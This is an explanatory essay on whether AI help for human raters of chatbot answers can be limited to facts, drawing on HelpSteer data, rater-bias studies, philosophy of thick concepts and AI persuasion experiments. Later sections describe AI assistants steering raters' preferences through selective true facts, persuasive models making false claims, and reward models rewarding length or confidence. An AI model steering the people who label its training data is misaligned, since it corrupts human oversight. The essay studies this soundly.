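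The opposite mistake is to treat a creative prompt as purely a matter of values when the answers also contain factual claims. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) selected creative and everyday requests from LMArena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, and left out those that needed technical accuracy. It found no single set of preferences that users shared, which makes such prompts good candidates for a ban on AI help. But a poem about the first moon landing can give the wrong year, and a rater without AI help might miss the error.

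Sorting by prompt would also make the effect of AI help hard to separate from the effect of the subject. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that the type of prompt therefore matches the rater's goal perfectly, so a reward model can easily confuse the two. Similarly, if raters had AI help with every mathematics prompt and no poetry prompt, nobody could tell whether a difference between the two sets of labels came from the help or the subject.

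### By field

A project could instead allow AI help with some fields on a rater's form. The HelpSteer datasets are a good test of this because their raters score correctness and helpfulness separately. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used at least three raters per answer, up from one in the original HelpSteer.

If raters agreed much more on facts than on values, a project could use agreement to find the factual fields. The table below reports agreement as weighted kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Large disagreements lower it more than small ones.

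| HelpSteer2 field | Agreement between raters | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.706 | |
| Correctness | 0.715 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.387 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.416 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.536 | 0.060 |

Raters agreed about as much on helpfulness as on correctness, both before the researchers clarified the guidelines (0.465 and 0.472) and after they removed the remaining samples with large disagreements (0.791 and 0.793). Raters agreed less on verbosity, even though how wordy an answer is seems more like a fact than how helpful it is. Researchers therefore can't use agreement to identify which fields are factual. Agreement also depends partly on how strictly they clean the data, and in this project they discarded about half of the scores they collected.

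Correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943. Correctness can therefore account for 89% of the variation in helpfulness (the square of the correlation), compared with 73% in the original HelpSteer. Someone who knew only an answer's correctness score could predict its helpfulness score with a typical error of about 0.4 points on the scale from 0 to 4.

Wang and colleagues think the correlation rose because newer models almost always write coherent answers, which leaves factual errors as the main difference between good and bad ones. Averaging several raters' scores probably also contributed, since it removes some of the random variation that weakens a correlation. The two scores could also move together because raters mark down the correctness of answers they dislike. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions the risk that a confident answer may persuade a rater even when it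 is wrong, and such an answer could receive high scores in both fields.

Whatever the cause, a correlation this high means that the two fields contain almost the same information. Giving raters separate fields does not make them give separate judgments. But the dataset includes both terrible and excellent answers, and serious errors dominate comparisons across that whole range, so the correlation does not show that helpfulness is 89% factual. A reward model has to learn from pairs of answers, many of which are close in quality. When raters in *HelpSteer2-Preference* compared the same answers directly, they consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, so something other than that score decided those comparisons.

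The correctness field also covers more than facts. HelpSteer3 calls it "Correctness/Completeness" and lets raters tick boxes for missing information, unmet requirements and "unwarranted refusal". Whether a refusal is unwarranted depends on what a model ought to help with. An answer can also lose points in this field for being too simple for a user who wants an expert explanation. If labels were divided by field, an AI could advise raters on all of these judgments.

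The strength of a preference might separate factual labels from value labels better than the name of a field does. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters were supposed to call an answer "slightly better" only when the two answers did not differ in correctness or in how well they followed instructions. After the researchers combined the raters' choices, a third of the pairs had this label. If raters had followed the guidelines exactly, these would be close to pure preference labels.

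There are reasons to doubt that slight preferences reflect only raters' values. The combined label is a rounded average, so it can hide strong disagreement between raters. The guidelines' example of a slight preference compares two explanations of photosynthesis, and the written reason for preferring one is partly that it includes additional facts. Raters also had to choose the shorter answer when two were otherwise tied, so some slight preferences reflect the project's policy rather than the rater's taste. The HelpSteer3 guidelines no longer require two answers to be equally correct for a slight preference.

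### By claim

A finer method is to divide each answer into factual claims and value judgments. Raters for *WebGPT* did this by hand, and Jain and colleagues' assistant did it automatically. In the Eiffel Tower example, the completion date would be a factual claim and the opinion that the view is worth the queue would be a value judgment. An AI could then check the year in a poem about the moon landing without advising the rater on whether the poem is good.

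RM-Bench, a test for reward models, isolates small errors by pairing a good answer from GPT-4o with a wrong version that differs by as little as one word. Wang and colleagues used it to test a reward model trained on HelpSteer3's general, STEM and code comparisons. The model preferred the correct version 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but 59.8% of the time when the wrong version was longer. A reward model trained on overall ratings can evidently prefer a longer answer despite a false claim in it, so a separate label for the claim would be useful.

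*RLBFF* (2025) applies a similar idea to raters' written comments about an answer. It splits the comments into principles that the answer either meets or fails, most commonly clarity, accuracy and relevance. The researchers discarded the 13.8% of principles that an answer met only partly. A project could treat accuracy as factual and clarity as mixed, even when both came from the same sentence of feedback. But a rater who mentions accuracy and ignores clarity has already made a value judgment about what matters, and the list of principles doesn't record it.

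Checking an answer claim by claim also misses what the answer leaves out. Every sentence in a guide to cleaning a bathroom might be true, but the guide might not warn that mixing bleach and ammonia produces a poisonous gas. An AI could tell the rater about the gas, but how much the missing warning should count depends partly on how cautious the rater thinks an answer should be. Many sentences combine a fact with an opinion. For example, whether tickets are "overpriced" depends on the price, which anyone can look up, and on what the visit is worth.

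Even perfect labels for every claim would not produce an overall rating, because someone has to decide how much each claim matters. The HelpSteer3 guidelines compare two answers to the question of who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. One correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets the date and city right but names England. Under the guidelines, raters should prefer the first answer despite its two errors, because it gets right what the user asked for. The question makes that priority obvious, but raters comparing long answers about moving abroad could agree on every error and still disagree about which answer is better.

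### By the cause of disagreement

The last method classifies pairs after raters have labelled them. Two raters who disagree may both be right if the dispute is about tone, but not if it is about a date. A project could therefore collect several labels for each pair, find out why raters disagreed, and allow AI help only where the cause was factual.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for these causes in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons with four raters each. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers, unless every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. The researchers developed a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them coded another 50 from each to check their agreement, which was only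 moderate, at just under 0.6 on the basic version of kappa.

| What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| How to read an unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing because the model lacks an ability | 4% | 4% |
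| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including invented facts and broken output | 14% | 24% |

A pair could have several causes, so the shares cannot be added up to find how much disagreement is about facts or values. Still, errors appeared much less often than length. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects what individual raters like, although developers often treat it as random error. The samples are small, so a share of 14% could easily be 7% or 21% in the full dataset. The zeros for safety in HelpSteer2 probably reflect the choice of prompts, because its raters had to flag unsafe content.

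Errors are the most awkward category for the rule because a single "error" label can cover two kinds of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues attribute disagreements over errors to some raters not noticing them and others noticing them but considering them less serious. AI help could correct oversights, but raters who disagree about how serious an error is may both know all the facts.

Some disagreements between raters are about neither facts nor values. When a prompt is unclear, raters may be judging answers to different questions. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey research on disagreement between annotators. They trace it to the data, the task design and the annotators themselves, and explain that these causes interact. An ambiguous sentence may mean different things to people from different backgrounds. Raters also contradict themselves, as Ghafouri and colleagues found.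 In a study of four language tasks cited in the survey, raters did so about 25% of the time. A disagreement between two such raters may not reveal anything about facts or values.

Agreement between raters is no easier to interpret than disagreement. Raters may agree because they share a taste, because the facts are obvious, or because they all missed the same error. The method does not cover the 61% of MultiPref pairs and 76% of HelpSteer2 pairs on which raters did not diverge.

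Before it has any labels, a project also has to decide whether raters may use AI. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict which pairs would divide people. Their best models could tell a divisive pair from one with high agreement about 62% of the time in MultiPref and 65% in HelpSteer2, where guessing would give 50%. This is far too unreliable to decide who gets help. Many projects also discard the evidence of disagreement. HelpSteer3 excluded comparisons with large disagreements, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. The rule would need to tell these two explanations apart.

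### What benchmarks manage to separate

Researchers who build benchmarks have had more success, because they can choose questions that fall clearly into one category. JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of answers from GPT-4o and 270 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. An objective check determines which answer in each pair is better. Before HelpSteer3, the highest JudgeBench score for a reward model was 64.3%. HelpSteer3's best conventional reward model reached 73.7%, and a model that wrote a critique before scoring, and averaged 32 attempts, reached 78.6%. Newer models have probably passed these 2025 results.

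Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has separate parts for correctness and preference. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), the correctness part has 2,555 prompts from tests with verifiable answers, and 32 answers to each prompt. The preference part has 16,038 pairs from people's votes on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). But those people voted for the better answer overall, and some surely chose an answer because it was correct. PPE therefore separates correctness from judgments that mix correctness with values, which is easier than separating correctness from values alone.

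*Beyond Correctness* (2025) comes closer to isolating preference. Its benchmark has 1,800 pairs of creative and other writing in English and Chinese, which the researchers matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length. Standard reward models did little better than chance on these pairs, although models that reasoned in writing before choosing scored about 29 percentage points higher. Perhaps standard reward models learn mostly from objective differences. If so, a reward model that does well on overall ratings may still have learned little about what people like.

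Recent models still have trouble separating substance from style. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a small, unofficial test in which GPT-6 picked the best of four answers 75% of the time on 100 prompts from RewardBench 2. This score doesn't measure correctness alone, because the benchmark covers safety as well as factuality and mathematics (*Many Voices, One Reward*, 2026). The test also showed that judges with similar scores differed greatly in how susceptible they were to a misleading style. A project that asked an AI to sort its labels, or to check only the facts, could therefore choose a model with a good score and still get advice influenced by style.

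### How much can a project assign?

Nobody appears to have measured what share of a preference dataset is purely factual or purely a matter of values. The combined labels in *HelpSteer2-Preference* allow a rough guess about the value side. Raters slightly preferred one answer in a third of pairs, and if they followed the guidelines, perhaps these comparisons were mainly about preference. Another 22% had no overall winner because raters disagreed. In the remaining 45%, one answer was "better" or "much better", which the guidelines allowed for correctness, missed instructions, clarity or formatting. The label alone doesn't show what decided the comparisons in these last two groups.

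Preferences from ordinary use are probably harder to divide than these figures suggest, because HelpSteer3 excluded requests for medical, legal and financial advice and requests for unsafe content. To judge responses to such requests, a rater often has to combine disputed facts with a view about how much risk is acceptable.

A project can confidently treat answers that a program can check as factual labels, along with most specific claims about dates, quantities and sources. It can treat a comparison as a preference label if it first confirms that the answers are equally accurate and complete. Coyne's advice to choose the raters' role separately for each kind of question works for these labels. It doesn't work for a single overall rating, because the rater has already combined the factual and value questions. Many judgments of helpfulness, tone and harm would still mix the two even on a more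 detailed form.

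## Why do helpfulness, tone and harm fall on both sides?

Ratings of helpfulness, tone and harm are hard to classify because each one combines several judgments, only some of which are factual. Suppose a user with a bad headache asks how many 500 mg paracetamol tablets an adult can take in a day, and adds that they are frightened of taking too many. The packet leaflet gives a maximum of eight in 24 hours. Answer A is correct but curt: "Eight. Leave four hours between doses." Answer B says it is sensible to check and sympathises about the headache, but gets the limit slightly wrong, telling the user they can safely take up to ten.

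A rater who chooses between these answers has to make at least four judgments, whether or not the form asks for them.

| Judgment | Factual part | Value part |
|---|---|---|
| Is the dose right? | Whether the answer matches the leaflet | None, once the project has chosen the leaflet as its standard |
| How dangerous is the error? | How likely two extra tablets are to injure someone, and how badly | How much risk is acceptable |
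| Does the tone suit a worried reader? | How worried readers react to each answer | Which reaction an answer should aim for |
| How much should tone count against the error? | What happens to readers who get each answer | How to weigh those outcomes against each other |

Two extra tablets might not harm a healthy adult but could injure someone with liver disease, or someone who takes that many every day. An AI could help a rater estimate how likely an injury is. But two raters could agree on that likelihood and still disagree about whether the answer is dangerous, because they accept different levels of risk in medical advice.

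Some projects already record an error and its seriousness separately. For *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural and linguistic errors, 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh highlighted errors in language models' answers, labelled each error by type and rated its seriousness as high, medium or low. Two language models then looked for errors people might have missed, and both human annotators had to confirm anything the models found. The AI helped find errors, but whether something is a cultural error depends partly on what a community considers acceptable.

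Judging the tone of the two answers also involves both facts and values. Worried readers might feel dismissed by answer A, or they might find it easier to follow than answer B. A survey could show how they react, but whether an answer should calm people down or keep them a little afraid of the drug is a value judgment.

### Why the weighting stays a value judgment

Suppose the raters have agreed on everything except the last judgment. On a scale from 0 to 4, they give answer A 4 for accuracy and 1 for warmth, and answer B 2 for accuracy and 4 for warmth. If accuracy has weight w and warmth has the remaining weight, 1 − w, the totals are

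A = 4w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 3w

B = 2w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − 2w

Answer A scores higher whenever w, the weight on accuracy, is above 0.6. A rater who gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 chooses A, by 3.1 to 2.6, and one who gives it 0.5 chooses B, by 3.0 to 2.5. They agree on every score, so more fact-checking would not resolve their disagreement.

How much weight to give warmth depends on value judgments as well as facts. If frightened readers ignore curt answers and follow kind ones, warmth prevents some overdoses, and an AI could estimate how many. But someone has to decide that preventing overdoses is the goal before that estimate can set the weight. A company that wanted satisfied customers would get a different weight from the same facts. Even with a perfect forecast of injuries and needless worry, someone would still have to decide how much worry is as bad as one injury.

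A project can set the priority in its guidelines instead of leaving it to raters, as HelpSteer3's guidelines do for the question about Euro 2024. The guideline writers then make the value judgment. No project can avoid making it, because, as Coyne points out, combining several qualities into one reward gives each a weight. He thinks developers should choose the raters' role for this weighting too. For the authority role, he suggests asking raters, as representatives of their community, "how would you weigh the importance of helpfulness and harmfulness?"

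When a form asks only for an overall score, it is hard to tell how much weight raters gave each quality of an answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tried to estimate these weights. One group of raters marked ten kinds of error in 900 answers, and a different group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. As with the disagreements over errors in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, the score doesn't show whether raters missed the factual errors or just cared less about them.

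### How tone changes factual labels

A second experiment by Hosking and colleagues suggests that raters miss many factual errors, and miss more when an answer sounds confident. The researchers had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They used hidden instructions to tell the models to sound cautious and uncertain in some answers, and authoritative and persuasive in others. The researchers then asked raters recruited through Prolific to check facts with Wikipedia or Google and mark whether each answer contained a factual error. They also carefully checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rate.

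| Style of answer | Answers in which raters reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters reported the most errors in cautious answers and the fewest in assertive ones, but the researchers found the opposite. The raters' reported error rate was over half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, about a fifth of it for ordinary answers and less than a tenth of it for assertive ones.

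These figures leave out answers that refused the request. The researchers based their estimates on at most about 60 answers in each style, and they acknowledge that their own checks may have been biased. The instructions also changed more than tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. That would explain why cautious answers had fewer errors, but not why raters reported more errors in them.

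Irrelevance also affected the factual labels. As a test of attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the same model had written to a different prompt. Being irrelevant did not make these answers less accurate, and raters had instructions to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, but they still marked the answers as less factual. The researchers suspect that raters form a quick impression of whether an answer is good and then expect a bad answer to contain errors.

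A later experiment supports the finding about tone while keeping the content fixed. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one explanation each of why an AI judged the behaviour in a picture and a short story morally acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers planted an error in most of the explanations and varied the tone by swapping a few words, such as "might" for "definitely". They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

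When the AI's wording was hedged, 50.4% of participants reported an error, compared with 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Confident wording had almost no effect on how much participants agreed with the AI's judgment or said they trusted it. The percentages appear to include explanations without a planted error, so they don't measure missed errors alone. The experiment used explanations of moral judgments and a different task, so it doesn't replicate the earlier one. But it does make it less likely that the earlier result came only from differences in content.

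Neither experiment tested kindness, so it isn't clear that sympathy alone would make a rater overlook the error in answer B. But the answer also says assertively that ten tablets are safe, and a rater might accept the claim for that reason. This supports allowing AI help with facts, because a quotation from the leaflet would show the rater the correct number whatever the answer's tone. If the AI gives a verdict instead, the results from Park and colleagues suggest that confident wording could make raters check it less carefully.

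Tone can also be inaccurate. If answer B had given the correct limit but added "you have nothing to worry about", the reassurance might still be false. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) tries to separate errors of tone from errors of fact in statistical analyses written by language models. A language model judge compares each of 480 analyses with a correct interpretation of the data. It records whether the conclusion is wrong, whether only the tone has shifted, and whether the analysis presents a result as better or more meaningful than the data justify. The last of these concerns both tone and fact. Raters of ordinary answers rarely have a correct interpretation to compare against.

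### How values enter factual labels

Labels that look purely factual depend on a standard of accuracy, and somebody has to choose it. Jain and colleagues' raters could label a sentence "Accurate", "Inaccurate", "Unsupported", "Disputed" or "Doesn't require attribution". To calculate accuracy, the researchers counted every label except "Accurate" as inaccurate.

The choice is easiest to defend for "Doesn't require attribution", the label for sentences without a factual claim. The researchers had already removed every sentence that any of their trained fact-checkers had given this label, so a rater who chose it was probably wrong. The choice is harder to defend for "Unsupported" and "Disputed", because an unsupported claim may be true and a disputed one may turn out to be right. Counting such claims as inaccurate makes sense if the aim is to stop a chatbot from misleading people, but less sense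 if the aim is to measure how often it says something false.

This choice could affect the dose example. If a rater finds that another country's health authority sets a lower limit for the same tablets, they could reasonably call answer A's limit of eight "Disputed" and answer B's limit of ten "Inaccurate". Combining the categories would then give both answers the same label, even though A follows the leaflet and B exceeds it.

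The instructions required other judgments of this kind. A claim counted as accurate if there was no reputable evidence against it, so raters had to decide which sources were reputable. An opinion or recommendation counted as accurate if it was "reasonable and widely held". If answer B recommended seeing a doctor about any headache that lasted three days, the rater would have to judge whether the advice was reasonable, and that judgment would count as a correctness label.

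Philosophers of science call one version of this problem inductive risk. As LSE's *Value-Added Science* explains, values help determine how much evidence people need before they accept or reject a hypothesis. Suppose the evidence gives a claim a probability p of being true. Let F be the cost of approving a false claim and R the cost of rejecting a true one. Approving the claim has the lower expected cost when

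p > F / (F + R)

If approving a false claim is as bad as rejecting a true one, a claim needs to be more than 50% likely to be true for a rater to approve it. If approving a false claim is nine times as bad, the claim needs to be more than 90% likely. Two raters who are both 80% sure that a dose is correct would label it differently if one used the first threshold and the other used the second, even though they agree about the evidence.

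This does not make correctness labels a matter of taste, because a project can choose its standard once and publish it, and an AI can then help raters apply it. Problems arise when the AI applies a standard that nobody can see. The assistant built by Jain and colleagues could rate a sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, but its overall rating on the test sentences was always accurate or inaccurate. Raters who saw only that rating would not have known whether the assistant had found clear evidence against a claim or no evidence either way. Raters who see quotations instead decide more of the rating themselves.

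### Harm, completeness and hedging

Harm mixes facts and values much as danger does, but whose judgment of it counts depends on which of Coyne's three roles raters have. He argues that a varied group of raters is useful even when they give evidence about harm as a fact, because people sometimes notice dangers to their own group that outsiders miss. An AI that drew every rater's attention to the same dangers could reduce that benefit.

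Completeness also mixes facts and values, as in the bathroom guide that didn't warn about bleach and ammonia. In Park and colleagues' experiment, people reported an error in 39.4% of explanations that left out an important step, compared with 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail. The researchers suggest that some missing steps may have seemed too obvious to mention. If so, some participants saw the gap but did not consider it an error.

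AI has the same difficulty. When Park and colleagues asked an AI to check the explanations, it found 31% of the omissions when asked generally about errors and 79% when told what kinds of error to look for. When asked specifically about omissions, it found 90%, but it also reported errors in half of the explanations that had none. An AI assistant's advice on completeness would therefore depend heavily on the wording of its instructions.

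Hedging is partly a factual matter, because an answer's confidence should match the evidence. Researchers could check whether a model is wrong more often when it writes "I think" than when it doesn't. How much hedging readers should tolerate is a preference. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, cautious answers got the lowest scores for overall quality, although the researchers found the fewest factual errors in them. This may be partly because the instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. More assertive answers also tended to score higher for quality, with a correlation of 0.68. A reward model trained on such scores could learn to favour confident answers even when the confidence isn't justified.

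### Who decides about tone, and about an election?

Even when the facts are clear, people can disagree about who should decide what a model does with them. Coyne gives the example of whether a model should sound excited or neutral. He sees no objective answer and thinks the designers have a strong claim to decide because it is their product and their reputation. Raters would then apply the designers' taste, though the raters might know something about customers that the designers don't.

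But elsewhere Coyne gives whether a tone is culturally appropriate as an example of something that depends on a community's standards. So "tone" can refer to different questions, each with a different authority. For answer B, a project could ask whether the sympathy follows the company's style guide, whether most worried people would welcome it, or whether the rater likes it. By the earlier argument about raters' roles, AI help is defensible for the first two questions but not for the last. If the only instruction on the form is "rate the tone", the rater doesn't know which question to answer, and the project can't apply the rule.

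Coyne's other example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Joe Biden won, and an AI could help any rater confirm it. But the rater also has to judge whether the model should take a position on a politically controversial subject. Coyne recommends giving that decision to representative raters with real authority, because a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

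The example shows that a correct factual answer doesn't settle what a model should do. Coyne's solution is more doubtful, because a representative group could vote for silence about a well-established result, and users might take the silence to mean the result is uncertain. Coyne allows that raters' authority may need limits, and a duty not to mislead people about settled facts would be a plausible one. The same question arises when a medical answer declines to give a dose and tells the user to ask a pharmacist. An AI could confirm that the answer contains no false statements, but not whether a frightened person with a headache should have been told the dose.

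### Words that describe and judge at once

The table of four judgments assumes that people can separate the factual part of a judgment from the value part. Some philosophers doubt that this is always possible. They distinguish "thin" words such as "good" and "wrong", which mostly evaluate, from "thick" ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, applying a thick word such as "kind", "tactful", "boorish" or "cruel" seems to involve both evaluation and description. A rater could easily use "kind" or "tactful" to explain choosing answer B.

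Bernard Williams brought the term "thick concept" into wide use with *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He argued that facts about the world limit how people can use words for these concepts, and that the words also give people reasons to act. People can't correctly call an insult tactful just because they approve of it, but calling an answer tactful normally counts in its favour. Hilary Putnam argued more broadly in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that such words show facts and values to be entangled, with no sharp line between them. A historian can use "cruel" to describe a king and explain why his subjects rebelled, while a parent can use it to condemn a teacher.

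John McDowell gave another reason for doubt, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* calls the disentangling argument. If "patronising" were just a description plus disapproval, someone who knew only the description should be able to tell which new answers people would call patronising. McDowell doubted that they always could, because patronising answers may have nothing in common except what people object to in them. Answer B tells the user that it is sensible to check, and a list of its features, such as praise and gentle wording, might not show whether this is patronising or kind.

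R. M. Hare took the opposing view, that thick words do have separate parts. He thought people could agree on the descriptive meaning of such a word while rejecting the evaluation that usually comes with it. A doctor who thinks medical advice should be blunt can agree that answer B avoids hurting the user's feelings without thinking this makes it a better answer. Hare's view works for some words, but the description often contains another value judgment. Sliwa, for example, defines a rude email as one that would reasonably offend its recipient, so someone still has to decide which offence is reasonable.

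If thick words can be separated into descriptive and evaluative parts, a project can replace "Is the tone kind?" with descriptive questions, such as whether the answer acknowledges the user's fear. An AI could help with those questions, and the rater alone would decide whether acknowledging the fear makes the answer better. The rule would then work for tone, though the form would be longer.

If the descriptive and evaluative parts of thick words can't be separated, AI help in deciding whether an answer is kind always includes some help in deciding whether it is good. Read strictly, the rule would then ban AI help with kindness, rudeness and harm, and allow it only for questions such as the number of tablets. But an AI might still use these words well, so the ban would still make most sense when a project is meant to collect raters' own reactions, and less when it is meant to find out how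 a community uses the word.

Another position lies between these two. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova discusses "mixed claims", empirical generalisations about things such as health and well-being, whose definitions depend on a standard of what is good. She thinks science should keep these claims and develop principles for using them legitimately. In an interview, 3:16's *On the Science of Wellbeing*, she mentions the view that scientists could remove the values by treating "wellbeing" as a technical term.

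In labelling, this would mean that people openly choose a definition before an AI helps anyone apply it. A project might define a harmful answer as one that tells a reader to exceed the limit on the leaflet. That definition is a value judgment that others can dispute, since it ignores the harm of frightening someone. But once the project adopts it, an AI can help a rater see that answer B is harmful. The rater would still have to decide without the AI how much answer B's kindness should count in its favour.

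## Can AI help with the facts be kept from shaping the preference?

If an AI tells a rater that answer B gets the paracetamol limit wrong, the rater can't ignore this when choosing between the answers, and shouldn't, since most people who ask about a safe dose want the right one. Factual help will change some overall ratings even if the AI never mentions preferences. Whether this is a problem depends on how the help changes them.

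One way AI help with facts can change a preference is by correcting a false belief. For example, a rater who believes that ten tablets a day are safe learns that the limit is eight, and switches from the kind answer to the curt one. The rater's values are the same, but they now have a more accurate view of what they are choosing.

The other route is steering, where the AI changes the rater's preference through selection, emphasis or wording, without correcting any error. Suppose the rater already knew the limit, but the AI adds three paragraphs about liver failure. The rater may give the dose more weight as a result, even though every sentence was true.

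An AI assistant can steer a rater's preference without anyone intending it to. For example, it might put a tick or a cross beside each claim in an answer. A chatty answer with six correct statements and one dangerous mistake would get six ticks and a cross, while a curt answer with two correct statements would get two ticks. A rater who only glanced at the ticks could easily think the chatty answer was more reliable.

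Some help is hard to assign to either route. For example, a rater may not know that paracetamol can damage the liver. Telling them fills a gap in their knowledge rather than correcting a mistake. It may improve their choice, but the AI still chose that fact over others that favoured the other answer.

### Telling the routes apart

One rater's changed label doesn't show which route changed it, but a project can find out by comparing groups. Suppose it randomly divides raters into four groups. Within each group, half the raters see the original answers, where B gives the wrong limit. The other half see a version in which B gives the right limit, so neither answer contains an error. The groups get different help:

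- The first gets none.
- The second gets neutral help, which quotes the leaflet's limit and adds nothing.
- The third gets the same quotation, plus true material about injuries from overdoses, which favours A.
- The fourth gets the same quotation, plus true material about patients who ignore advice that sounds dismissive, which favours B.

The table gives hypothetical results.

| Help | Share choosing A when B has the wrong limit | Share choosing A when both limits are right |
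|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 30% |
| Neutral | 66% | 33% |
| Slanted towards A | 74% | 41% |
| Slanted towards B | 56% | 24% |

Neutral help raised A's share by 24 points when B had an error and by 3 points when it didn't. The 3 points can't come from correcting an error, so perhaps quoting a leaflet makes accuracy seem more important. If that effect was the same when B had an error, the correction accounts for about 21 of the 24 points.

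The difference between the two slanted groups' choices measures steering. Both groups saw the quotation that shows B's error, but their choices differ by 18 points because of the other true material each group read. When neither answer has an error, that material still produces a 17-point difference.

Real results would be messier. With 1,000 raters in each cell of the table, chance alone could produce a difference of about four points, so the project couldn't be sure the 3-point shift was real. Subtracting the shift also assumes it is the same in both versions. Someone also has to decide what counts as neutral, which is harder for a long answer about moving abroad than for a number on a leaflet.

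The slanted groups show how far an assistant could move raters. To find out how far its own assistant moves them, the project would need to add a group that uses it. If 40% of that group chose A in the error-free version, the assistant would be acting much more like the one slanted towards A than like the neutral one.

Persuasion researchers already use opposed groups of this kind. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment, published in *Nature*, that randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot favouring either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

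### Facts as a means of persuasion

The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that an AI changes opinions most effectively by supplying facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk to language models about political issues. The models had instructions to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with it before and after the conversation.

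The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, the largest effect of the eight. Telling the model to reframe the issue around people's moral values moved opinions less than the plain instruction did. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

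Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to check more than 466,000 of the claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81% of the claims were accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When told to concentrate on facts, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.

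The false claims were probably a by-product of making more claims. When the researchers told another model to use invented information, it made slightly more false claims but was not clearly more persuasive. Checking an assistant's accuracy would therefore not be enough to prevent it from steering raters.

A second set of experiments, with the same lead researcher, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research the issues in advance. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half each time.

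The researchers then limited the AI to human length and speed. Its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no longer more persuasive than debaters who had since received extra coaching. The limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so this result alone doesn't show that making fewer claims removed the AI's advantage. However, across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

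People were also poor at noticing false claims. Participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had "lied or made things up" when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were linked as strongly as true ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

One of the 2026 experiments comes closer to measuring a plain preference, because participants decided what to do with their own money. They could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI that described what individual donations achieve raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

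None of these participants were raters, and the AI had instructions to persuade them, which a fact-checking assistant would not have, so the effect sizes can't be used as estimates for labelling projects. The experiments also don't separate correcting people's facts from steering their preferences. Someone who gives more after learning what a pound can buy may simply be better informed.

The format also differs, since a rater usually reads a short panel beside two answers rather than having a ten-minute conversation about them. Hackenburg and colleagues had some people read a single 200-word persuasive message, which is more like a panel. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than the message, which implies that the message still moved opinions by about seven points. But participants may have cared more about immigration or taxes than a rater cares about two chatbot answers, and weaker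 preferences are probably easier to change.

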